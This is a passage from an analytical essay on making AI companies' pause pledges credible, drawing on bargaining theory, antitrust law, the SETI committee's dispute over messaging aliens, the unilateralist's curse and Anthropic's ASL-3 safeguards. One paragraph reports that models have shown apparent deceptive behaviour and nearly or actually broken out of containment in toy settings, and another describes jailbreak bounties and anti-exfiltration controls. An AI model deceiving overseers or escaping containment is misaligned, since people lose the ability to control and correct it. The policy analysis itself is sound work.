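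Evaluators who work inside a company could give staff a better option. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and METR's interviews let staff discuss non-public evidence with outsiders without breaking confidentiality. This arrangement would work best if employees could approach the evaluators without a manager's permission, and if the evaluators could tell a government body when the company refused to act. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. An evaluator bound by the same terms could warn the public that something was wrong, but might not be able to say what.

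## What makes a promise made in advance hold

Once the right people know that a model is dangerous, the company still has to do what it promised. By then the promise has become hard to keep, and the company may have good reasons to regret it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, starting with bargaining.

### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can see that he must take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

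In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of binding oneself as a bargaining tactic in graduate school, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The tactic works only if the other side can see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, a buyer who makes a commitment has made what Schelling called "a needless surrender of flexibility". Similarly, an AI company that pledges to pause hopes that regulators, customers or rivals will behave differently now if they expect it to pause later.

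Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a related problem in government policy. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the defences. Refusing to build defences was the government's best policy when it made the announcement, but not once the houses were there. The background paper for the economists' Nobel Prize (2004) calls this a problem of time consistency.

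The government in this example makes the best decision available at each point, yet ends up worse off than if a law had prevented the houses from being built. AI companies could easily face the same problem. If investors and customers expect a company to carry on whatever its tests find, they will make plans that depend on its next model. The company can then cite the harm to them as a reason not to pause.

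### A pledge to pause, in numbers

Suppose a company gains 3 from a pledge to pause if its next model crosses a threshold, provided that people believe the pledge. The gain might come from customers' trust or from better relations with regulators. There is a 50% chance that the model will cross the threshold. If it does, pausing will cost the company 4, while continuing will expose it to an expected loss of 2 from accidents and lawsuits. (These numbers are invented.)

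Once the model has crossed the threshold, pausing leaves the company 2 worse off than continuing. The chance of crossing it was only 50%, so in advance the expected loss from pledging to pause is 1. The pledge brings in 3, so a company that could bind itself would come out ahead by 2 on average. But after the threshold is crossed, the company already has the 3 and can avoid losing 2 by breaking its word. Outsiders who foresee this won't believe the pledge, so the company won't get the 3.

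This gives the company a reason to want a penalty for breaking its own promise. The penalty must exceed 2, or 4 if outsiders catch only half of all breaches. More generally:

minimum penalty = what the company saves by breaking the pledge ÷ the chance of getting caught

If outsiders caught only one breach in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

The chance of crossing the threshold does not appear in this formula. A company that puts the chance at 5% expects to lose only 0.1 by signing the pledge, so it may sign readily. But if its model does cross the threshold, the company will have as much reason to break the pledge as one that expected the crossing. Willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that a company will comply.

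The promise is harder to keep if a rival does not pause. Suppose that pausing now loses the company another 2 in customers and staff, and that it still expects to lose 1 during the pause because an accident with the rival's model would damage the whole industry. Its total expected loss if it pauses is then 7.

| | Rival also pauses, or no rival | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing | 4 | 7 |
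| Expected loss from continuing | 2 | 2 |
| Saved by breaking the pledge | 2 | 5 |
| Value of a binding pledge in advance | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Penalty needed if outsiders catch every breach | More than 2 | More than 5 |
| Penalty needed if they catch half | More than 4 | More than 10 |

The pledge is now barely worth making, and it needs a penalty two and a half times as large. If breaking it saved the company more than 6, the company would do better not to make it. The public may still want the pause, because the table includes only the company's losses. But the pause would also do the public less good, since the rival's model would still be dangerous.

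### Where the penalty could come from

The simplest device is a deposit that the company forfeits if it breaks the pledge, like the house buyer's $5,000. Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party might well accept, because it gets nothing if the buyer keeps his word. Similarly, an AI company could offer whoever would receive the deposit half of what it would save by breaking its pledge, and both would be better off. Schelling suggested making bets with so many people that renegotiating with all of them would cost too much. He also imagined institutions whose business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

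Ordinary contracts have the same weakness. A company could promise a customer that it will pause, and the customer could sue if it doesn't. But a customer who wants the new model may waive the promise. The company should instead make the promise to someone a breach would hurt, such as an insurer that would have to pay for an accident.

A company can also give the decision to someone else. Schelling's buyer might be an agent who cannot offer more than $16,000 because the board that set the limit cannot meet again for several months. An AI company could give an outside trustee a veto over releasing a model, or custody of part of the key needed to decrypt its weights. Then nobody would have to work out how large a penalty should be. A trustee would be better at preventing a release than at preventing use inside the company, where staff already have the model running. A trustee could also be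 wrong, and the company would have no quick way to overrule it. A trustee that served several companies would have more reason to hold firm, because giving in to one would damage its standing with the rest. Schelling thought car insurers could threaten to sue more credibly than drivers for much the same reason.

Public tests make breaches easier to catch. If they raised the chance of detection from 50% to 100%, the penalty needed would fall from 4 to 2. They also help put the company's reputation at stake, which requires people to know both what it promised and what it did. Redacted reports and thresholds with words like "significantly" make that harder. Kydland and Prescott preferred rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker had departed from them.

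But reputation matters only to someone who expects to need it later. Schelling observed that a union with many negotiations ahead of it can stake its reputation on one of them, while an employer that deals with no other union cannot. A company that expects its next model to decide the race may not care much whether people trust its later promises, in which case its reputation would restrain it least when the stakes were highest.

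A law can set a penalty that the company cannot negotiate away, and it can make rivals pause too. In the example, a pause by rivals would cut the saving from a breach from 5 to 2, so a smaller penalty would be enough. None of the other devices does both unless rivals agree to it. But if the fine is smaller than the saving, a company may breach anyway and pay it.

### Who may amend the promise

All these devices fail if the company can easily rewrite the promise. Suppose a breach carries a penalty of 100, but amending the policy does only 1 unit of harm through bad publicity. When the threshold is crossed, the company will break its promise by amending the policy, save 2 and avoid the penalty. Most frontier safety frameworks let the company that wrote them amend them, and Anthropic replaced its own in 2026.

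Schelling's examples suggest that timing matters as much as who has the authority to change a commitment. American negotiators can hold a firm position if a law limits what they may concede and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it. Kydland and Prescott wanted rule changes to be difficult and slow "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

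Two years is too long for AI, since OpenAI's models went from a High rating in cybersecurity to a possible Critical one in about six months. It might be better to let a company tighten its rules immediately, but require a wait of several months and approval from someone outside management before it can loosen them. The looser rules should also not apply to any model already in training, because the company will be tempted to make exceptions for those models.

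The short post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers another remedy for promises that weaken as the danger approaches. It proposes that AI companies act as if they had written their commitments several years ago, and take the precautions they would have promised then. According to the post, a commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or broke out of containment in a toy example, and models have since done or nearly done both. This is a useful check on whether standards have slipped, but it can't serve as a commitment, because people will disagree about what a company would have promised, and nobody has relied on a promise the company never made.

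### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, made the case for if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example was a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The model might cross the threshold, which he called a tripwire, if it gave a person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He imagined this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer could then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

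Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about the future could still agree on such a rule. Those who expected the danger soon would get protection soon, and those who thought it remote would expect to pay for little more than testing. The rule would also give testers a clear question to answer and help companies plan. Anthropic, for instance, said several of its teams had to hire quickly to have safeguards ready in time.

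The compromise is an advantage, but as the 5% example shows, people who sign because they expect never to have to act on the commitment may change their minds when the time comes. Karnofsky thought that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low, because companies would race toward large commercial opportunities and cheaper AI would bring in more competitors. He saw the commitments as prototypes that companies would use to learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Auditors and formal standards would follow, and governments could then turn the proven practices into regulation, perhaps starting about two years later.

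His plan therefore starts with promises and adds the penalty later. That makes sense if the penalty is in place before dangerous models exist. He acknowledged that AI might progress too fast for this, and that the commitments might not be ready to contain the risks.

### Pausing together, and competition law

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would deal with the rival directly. Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

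1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. While work is paused, researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

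In the worked example, a scheme like this could reduce the saving from a breach to 2, down from 5. However, competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, which is what competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

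Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on the version.

| Version | Why companies pause | US antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | Considerable, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Still a risk, but independent and objective tests would help the defence |
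| Pausing requirements | Law or regulation | None for companies that comply |

The legally safest private promise is also the weakest, because no company can count on the others. In June 2026, Felstead pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defecting) would also help prove that competitors had made an agreement. He was responding to an offer from Anthropic, which expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

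A safety defence might not succeed even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thought courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubted that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. A company that lost could owe three times the damages. He argued in an earlier Lawfare article that the perception of legal risk alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield examined similar conflicts with a focus on EU law.

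On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The same day, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said publicly that they agreed with him. Six days later, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. They did not object to each company slowing down on its own. The case therefore depends partly on whether a public proposal and several public replies amount to an agreement.

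Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

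That suspicion is reasonable, since a pause could also protect the companies already in the lead. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and one recalled industries' long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many would have welcomed official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would help with the mutual-auditor version, which is the hardest to classify. But subscribers and state governments could still sue, so only a law requiring companies to pause would largely remove the problem.

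### Narrow and costly escape clauses

A serious objection to making promises so hard to break is that the people who write them know little about the models they will apply to, so a rigid promise could force a company to do harm. The company might have to withdraw a model over a test that later proved worthless, while hospitals were using that model to fend off a cyberattack. Schelling warned that people who commit themselves risk taking an immovable position that the other side can't accept. Karnofsky acknowledged that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

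A company can still commit in advance to a rule that specifies different actions for different circumstances, as long as it writes the exceptions beforehand and outsiders can check whether they apply. Karnofsky suggested, for example, that a company could stop keeping its commitments if a rival that wasn't keeping them was close to building more capable models.

This clause addresses a real problem, but it is too broad. The company would probably judge for itself what counts as "close" and "more capable", and when several developers are near the frontier, the company could nearly always find one that seemed to qualify. Two companies with the same clause might each point to the other and both stop complying. The clause would also let a company drop all its commitments, even though a rival's progress is no reason to store a dangerous model less securely.

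A fee could discourage self-serving readings of the clause. In the worked example, breaking the pledge saves the company 2 if the rival pauses and 5 if it doesn't. If the company can leave the pledge openly by paying 4, it will stay in the first case and leave in the second, and no one has to rule on what the rival is doing. The penalty for leaving secretly must be higher than the fee. If outsiders catch half of secret breaches, the penalty must exceed 8, or the company will prefer to cheat.

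The fee would have to be large enough to hurt a very rich company. It would also reflect only what the company stands to lose, and the danger to everyone else may be just as great when a rival carries on. The clause should therefore release the company only from the part of the promise that the rival has made too costly to keep. For example, the company might be allowed to resume training but still have to protect the weights, monitor the model and keep it from the public. The release should also expire after a few months, so that the company has to pay again to continue.

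## The astronomers' rule against replying, and the dispute over unsolicited messages

The First Protocol's rule against replying has two gaps. Replies are supposed to wait for international consultations, but there is still no agreed procedure for holding them. The rule also covers only replies, so anyone who has not detected a signal can send a message to any star without consulting anybody.

The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics acknowledged in a 1996 position paper that proposals to signal civilizations we have not detected "raise essentially the same question" as a reply. In both cases, a few people would speak for everyone, and nobody could take the message back.

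### The draft Second Protocol

Michaud led the subcommittee that tried to close both gaps. Its members tried to settle who should decide whether humankind sends messages and how to make that decision, but not what the decision should be. They thought it was too early for a formal international agreement, so they proposed a non-binding declaration, pointing out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had begun as one.

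The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) would have brought the decision to the United Nations. The UN's space committee and other bodies would hold consultations open to every interested state and aim for a consensus. The General Assembly would then consider whether to send a message and what it should say. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public could read it first. Because many years could pass between messages, states should also consider a permanent institution to manage the exchange.

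Under the eighth principle of the declaration, no state should send a communication until "appropriate international consultations have taken place", and states should not cooperate with attempts to communicate that do not conform to the declaration. The principle applies to both replies and unsolicited messages.

The duty not to cooperate was a clever way to reach private senders, because a government could stop a message by refusing the use of its transmitter, without having to prosecute anyone. According to Centauri Dreams' *Active SETI and the Public* (2007), most facilities capable of such transmissions still belonged to governments or to large organizations answerable to public opinion. But a sender needs only one willing facility, so the plan required every government with a suitable dish to take part. The Academy presented the draft to the United Nations, but governments never adopted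 it.

### Zaitsev's transmissions

People had been sending messages into space long before the draft. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) dates the first, a transmission to Venus, to 1962. In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward a star cluster some 25,000 light-years away. It was more a symbolic gesture than an attempt to start a conversation.

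Alexander Zaitsev, a radio astronomer at the Russian Academy of Sciences, chose much closer targets. Using a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, he sent a message called Cosmic Call in 1999, the Teen-Age Message in 2001 and a second Cosmic Call in 2003. He worked with Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), the two had devised a system of symbols that they hoped aliens could learn and use to respond. The targets of the 1999 message were between 32 and 70 light-years away, so the earliest reply could arrive in about 2063.

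Probably no one could pick up these messages. The physicist James Benford and John Billingham, the former chair of the SETI committee, calculated how far away a receiver could clearly detect the first Cosmic Call. Centauri Dreams published their figures in its obituary of Zaitsev. A dish like the one at Evpatoria could detect the message from about 3 light-years away, closer than the nearest star, and a very large radio telescope like the Square Kilometre Array could detect it from 19 light-years.

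This does not quite show that the messages were harmless. The collecting area a receiver needs grows with the square of the distance, so at 32 light-years it would have to be about 2.8 times as large as in the second case, other things being equal. That would be a modest increase for a civilization older than ours.

Benford debated Zaitsev in 2010 and came away thinking that Zaitsev did not much care whether anyone received the messages. Zaitsev believed that humankind should transmit as a matter of principle, so critics could not persuade him by showing that his signals were too weak.

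### How the committee dropped the wider rule

In October 2004 Michaud presented a simplified and broadened declaration to the SETI committee. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Minutes* (2004) record that one member, Allen Tough, found it "too controlling" because it barred the public from making their own transmissions. Michaud answered that it was only a guideline with no basis in law. At the same meeting, the committee unanimously accepted Dutil as a member.

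Seth Shostak, who chaired the committee, wrote in the International Academy of Astronautics' *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006 that members had debated the draft for a year. Many thought that its rule on unsolicited messages was "both an unenforceable and undesirable statement" and that SETI researchers should not have to dissuade the rest of the world from something perfectly legal. In a straw vote over several months, members overwhelmingly preferred to limit the Second Protocol to replies. Members at the annual meeting in Fukuoka, Japan, in October 2005 then voted unanimously to do so. Shostak reported that he had assembled a small group to make the changes because Michaud could not "for personal reasons".

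David Brin, an astronomer and science fiction writer who had worked on the protocols, gave a very different account in *Shouting At the Cosmos*. Brin, who was angry about the change, wrote that Shostak and several others abruptly balked when the draft seemed ready, and defended their position only in a few brief emails among fewer than a dozen people. He also wrote that Michaud was close to resigning in frustration, which does not fit well with "personal reasons".

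Brin is probably right that few people took part, since only nine members had attended the 2004 meeting. But Shostak reports that the committee held a long vote and then a formal one, which undermines the claim that the change was sudden. The unanimous result suggests either that Brin's side had little support among the members or that its supporters did not attend. Shostak did not give the number of votes.

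The committee met again in Valencia, Spain, in October 2006. According to Centauri Dreams, members there deleted the call for consultation before any deliberate transmission. This seems to have completed the change begun at the Fukuoka meeting. Michaud had planned to propose a broader committee including planetary scientists, philosophers and historians. He resigned in September 2007.

Billingham resigned too, so the committee lost the two people most responsible for its having a protocol. Only a year before Michaud left, the Valencia meeting had inaugurated a lecture in Billingham's honour. In *Billingham Cutting Edge Lecture*, a message to those attending, Billingham said he was still working with Michaud on revising both protocols.

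Zaitsev agreed with them on one point. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he argued that decisions about transmitting required expertise beyond that of a highly specialized SETI group, and he wanted the Academy to set up a separate group for METI. In *Communicating with ETI*, Tough and Wang proposed a Human-ETI Communication Council if the committee would not fundamentally re-examine its protocols. People on both sides thought the committee was the wrong place to decide, but they disagreed about who should decide instead.

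### From Gliese 581 to the 2026 text

On October 9, 2008, a high-powered digital message left Earth for Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away with at least one known planet. Its senders broke no rule the Academy had adopted, because they were not replying to anyone and the Second Protocol was still a draft that the committee had voted to narrow.

The International Academy of Astronautics' later work focused on replies. According to its *Minutes of Meeting* (2009), four members, including Shostak and the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, agreed to send a revised First Protocol to the full membership for a vote. The Academy's SETI group adopted the revision, and a few days later, in October 2010, the Royal Society hosted a debate on METI in England. Shostak, Dumas and Zaitsev defended sending messages, while Brin, Benford and Michaud wanted a public discussion first.

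The critics appealed to the public again in 2015 with a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message. Its signatories included Brin, Michaud, Benford, the businessman Elon Musk, and Paul Davies, who had chaired the Academy's post-detection subcommittee.

Vakoch founded METI International the same year. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) describes its plans to run a transmission programme at Arecibo and other sites. According to Gertz, the organization meant to apply for telescope time in the ordinary way, and Vakoch wanted the approval of "peers" rather than a broad consensus. Gertz took "peers" to mean a handful of radio astronomers, who could judge whether a transmission would work but had no special authority to decide whether humankind should send it. Vakoch did invite dissent from advisers, though they could not stop a message. In a comment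 published with NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens*, a member of the organization's advisory council said that Vakoch had welcomed him as someone who argued against sending messages.

The International Academy of Astronautics' 2026 declaration excludes unsolicited messages (METI) in a footnote that calls them a "separate and distinct subject". Thirty years earlier, the Academy had treated unsolicited messages and replies as raising essentially the same question. The Academy has not written the consultation procedure either, so both gaps that Michaud's subcommittee set out to close remain open.

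Astronomers have never confirmed a detection, so nobody knows whether they would keep the rule on replies. Even Gertz, who wants governments to prohibit METI, acknowledged that METI's supporters generally accept the rule for replies. The attempt to extend the rule to people who disagreed with it failed. The critics had no power over the transmitters, and they lost the committee's support before any government adopted their draft.

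### The case for asking first

Gertz argued that aliens who can communicate with us are almost certain to be far more advanced than we are. Humans have been able to send and receive interstellar signals for less than a century, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first civilization to hear from us were also in its first century of doing so. We know nothing about its intentions, and if it wished us harm we might have no defence. Nobody can estimate how likely that is, but a message can't be taken back once it is sent.

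Michaud drew a more modest conclusion from the same ignorance. He wanted people to keep Earth's radio signals at or below their present strength until they knew more about who might be listening. SETI could continue under this limit. Waiting also has some value, because with better telescopes we may learn which nearby planets have life before we decide whether to contact them.

The lack of consent is a separate objection, and it would remain even if the risk were small. The people who send a message may be taking a risk for everyone on Earth, including people who will be alive hundreds of years later. *The Search for Technosignatures* points out that the senders cannot take responsibility for consequences that may arrive long after they die. Brin said he had only ever opposed METI without consultation. He wanted historians, biologists and others to examine the senders' assumptions in public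 before anyone transmitted.

Gertz thought it illogical to require consultation before a reply but not before a first message. If a first message prompted aliens to answer, humankind would already be in a conversation by the time the rule applied.

The distinction is easier to defend than Gertz allowed. After a detection, we would know that somebody was there to receive a message, and further observations might tell us more about them. A message sent before a detection will probably reach nobody, and people could wait forever for more information. An unsolicited message is therefore less likely to matter, but if somebody does receive it, the consequences could be just as serious, and the senders will have known even less about the recipient.

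### The case for sending

Supporters often argue that it is too late to hide. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Vakoch and Shostak maintained that aliens with somewhat better technology than ours could detect our ordinary radio leakage. Critics reply that this leakage is very weak. Shostak himself had said that aliens would need an antenna about the size of Manhattan to pick up our radio and television broadcasts.

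An antenna that size would be a major project for us, but critics like Gertz, who fear aliens powerful enough to destroy us from a great distance, can't easily assume that those aliens couldn't build one. Gertz conceded that an advanced civilization within 100 light-years might already have noticed us. But a powerful beam aimed at a star would be much easier to detect than leakage, so even civilizations that weren't looking very hard might notice it.

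Zaitsev's comparison with planetary radar is harder to dismiss. Astronomers bounce powerful radio beams off asteroids and planets, partly to learn which asteroids could hit Earth. In the abstract of a paper published with Centauri Dreams' *Calls Into the Cosmos* (2008), he calculated that hostile aliens were a million times more likely to detect the radar transmissions than the deliberate messages, because so few messages had been sent. He asked whether his critics wanted to shut down the radars as well.

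Critics answer that radar beams do not stay pointed at particular stars, so aliens would notice only a brief signal of uncertain origin. Gertz would also pause powerful radar transmissions when an asteroid passes in front of a star within about 1,000 light-years. That is consistent, though it could interrupt observations that protect us from a known danger to avoid a speculative one. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) treats leakage as an additional risk that does not excuse the risk from METI.

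Brin asked what a message could achieve if aliens already knew about us. Vakoch plausibly answered that they might know we exist but wait for us to make explicit contact before transmitting. He presented METI as an experiment to test whether a deliberate signal brings a reply. He also pointed out that SETI relies on somebody else being willing to transmit, so no civilization will hear anything if they all decide it is safer just to listen.

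This is a good reason for somebody to transmit, but it does not show that a small group may decide to do so for everyone. Scientists normally have wide freedom to choose their experiments because most experiments have little effect on people who did not agree to them. Supporters of METI think its risk is small enough for that freedom to apply, but critics disagree, and neither side has evidence that could change the other's mind.

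The last major argument for letting people send messages is that nobody can stop them. Brin reports that committee members told him voluntary moratoria don't work and that within 20 years millions of people would be able to transmit. Brin accepted the forecast but thought it was a reason to start the discussion immediately. The forecast weakens the draft Second Protocol, because governments cannot withhold transmitters from people who already own them.

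A reader of Centauri Dreams raised the related objection that those who ask for more debate have never said when it would end. The complaint is fair, since a pause with no deciding body and no end date works much like a ban. Critics who want only a discussion would be more convincing if they said who should run it and what result would allow a message to be sent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every potential sender is careful and well-meaning, leaving each of them free to decide creates a problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered an act that any member of a group can carry out alone. Suppose the act is in fact harmful, and each member has some chance of wrongly judging it safe. The most optimistic member decides what happens, so the chance of a mistake grows with the size of the group:

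chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each member's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of members. If five groups each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

| Groups able to act | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
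| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Cheaper transmitters would therefore increase the danger even if nobody became more reckless. The formula assumes the groups make mistakes independently. Astronomers who read the same papers may tend to be right or wrong together, which would make the 41% too high. The formula also can't show that METI is harmful, because that is one of its assumptions.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers deciding whether a model is safe to release. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that everyone acts for the common good, but a company also expects to profit from a release, so it may be more likely to release an unsafe model by mistake.

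Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, or ask how good the idea would seem if everyone else had decided against it. They can also keep their own opinion but defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. Zaitsev could have followed the last approach without changing his mind about aliens. Shostak described him as "somewhat of a lone wolf", so deferring to an honest guess about how other astronomers would vote would probably have meant not transmitting.

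The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who think an act is a bad idea may never acquire the means to do it, so a vote among those who can act may be biased towards action. A vote among radio astronomers could have this bias, and would also exclude nearly everyone the message might affect.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block something good. The draft Second Protocol called for recommendations that reflected a consensus, and the UN's space committee had 63 member states in 1996. If one objection were enough to block a message, and each state had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial one, the chance that a beneficial message would be blocked would be about 47%. A majority vote would avoid both extremes, though some states would have to accept a risk they had voted against.

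*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting against the wishes of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues cautioned that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. One failure they cite is Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which started a rabbit plague. Past successes are a weak guide to METI in any case, because a dissident's mistake seldom puts the whole world at risk.

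Biologists have shown that a voluntary moratorium can work. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. The pause was short, and those who accepted it included the scientists who would otherwise have done the experiments. Gertz proposed a similar conference on SETI and METI, but doubted that guidelines without penalties would deter the most determined senders.

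## What AI companies promised and did when thresholds were crossed

Astronomers have never had to apply their rule on replying to alien signals, but AI companies have had to act on their thresholds several times since May 2025. Each company wrote its own rule, ran most of the tests and judged whether it had complied, so most of the evidence about these cases comes from the companies.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first precaution

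In 2025 Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May, all of its models had needed only ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 required strong defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights by criminals and most other non-state attackers. Its threshold was similar to Anthropic's later threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

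The most useful part of the rule was what it required in cases of doubt. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and then check that the model didn't also need the next level of protection.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried.

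The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. A large model's weights take up so much space that, with this limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and might be caught first.

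Anthropic reported no delay to the release. It had decided to prepare the protections after launching Sonnet 3.7, when its tests suggested that the next models might need them, so they were nearly ready by the time the doubt arose. This is roughly how Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would work, with the threat of a hold leading companies to prepare protections early enough to avoid one.

But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, days before the release, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. These are people who have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak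 was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier. Karnofsky later said that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, so Anthropic might well have missed the older standard if it had interpreted that standard strictly.

Anthropic never found out whether Opus 4 needed the protections. When it announced a new policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. As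 a result, the protections, which were supposed to last until the tests were complete, had become permanent.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if it could not meet the ASL-3 standard or find an equally good temporary measure, it would withdraw the model from users or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

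Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has none of these promises. Anthropic divided the old policy into two parts: plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
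| Security against state attackers | A requirement at the higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| Future safeguards | Set by the next safety level | Public goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
| Account of the risk | Reports on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient | A report every three to six months on overall risk and the reasons for going ahead |
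| Outside review | Comments from outside experts | Full review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed important evidence from the public report |

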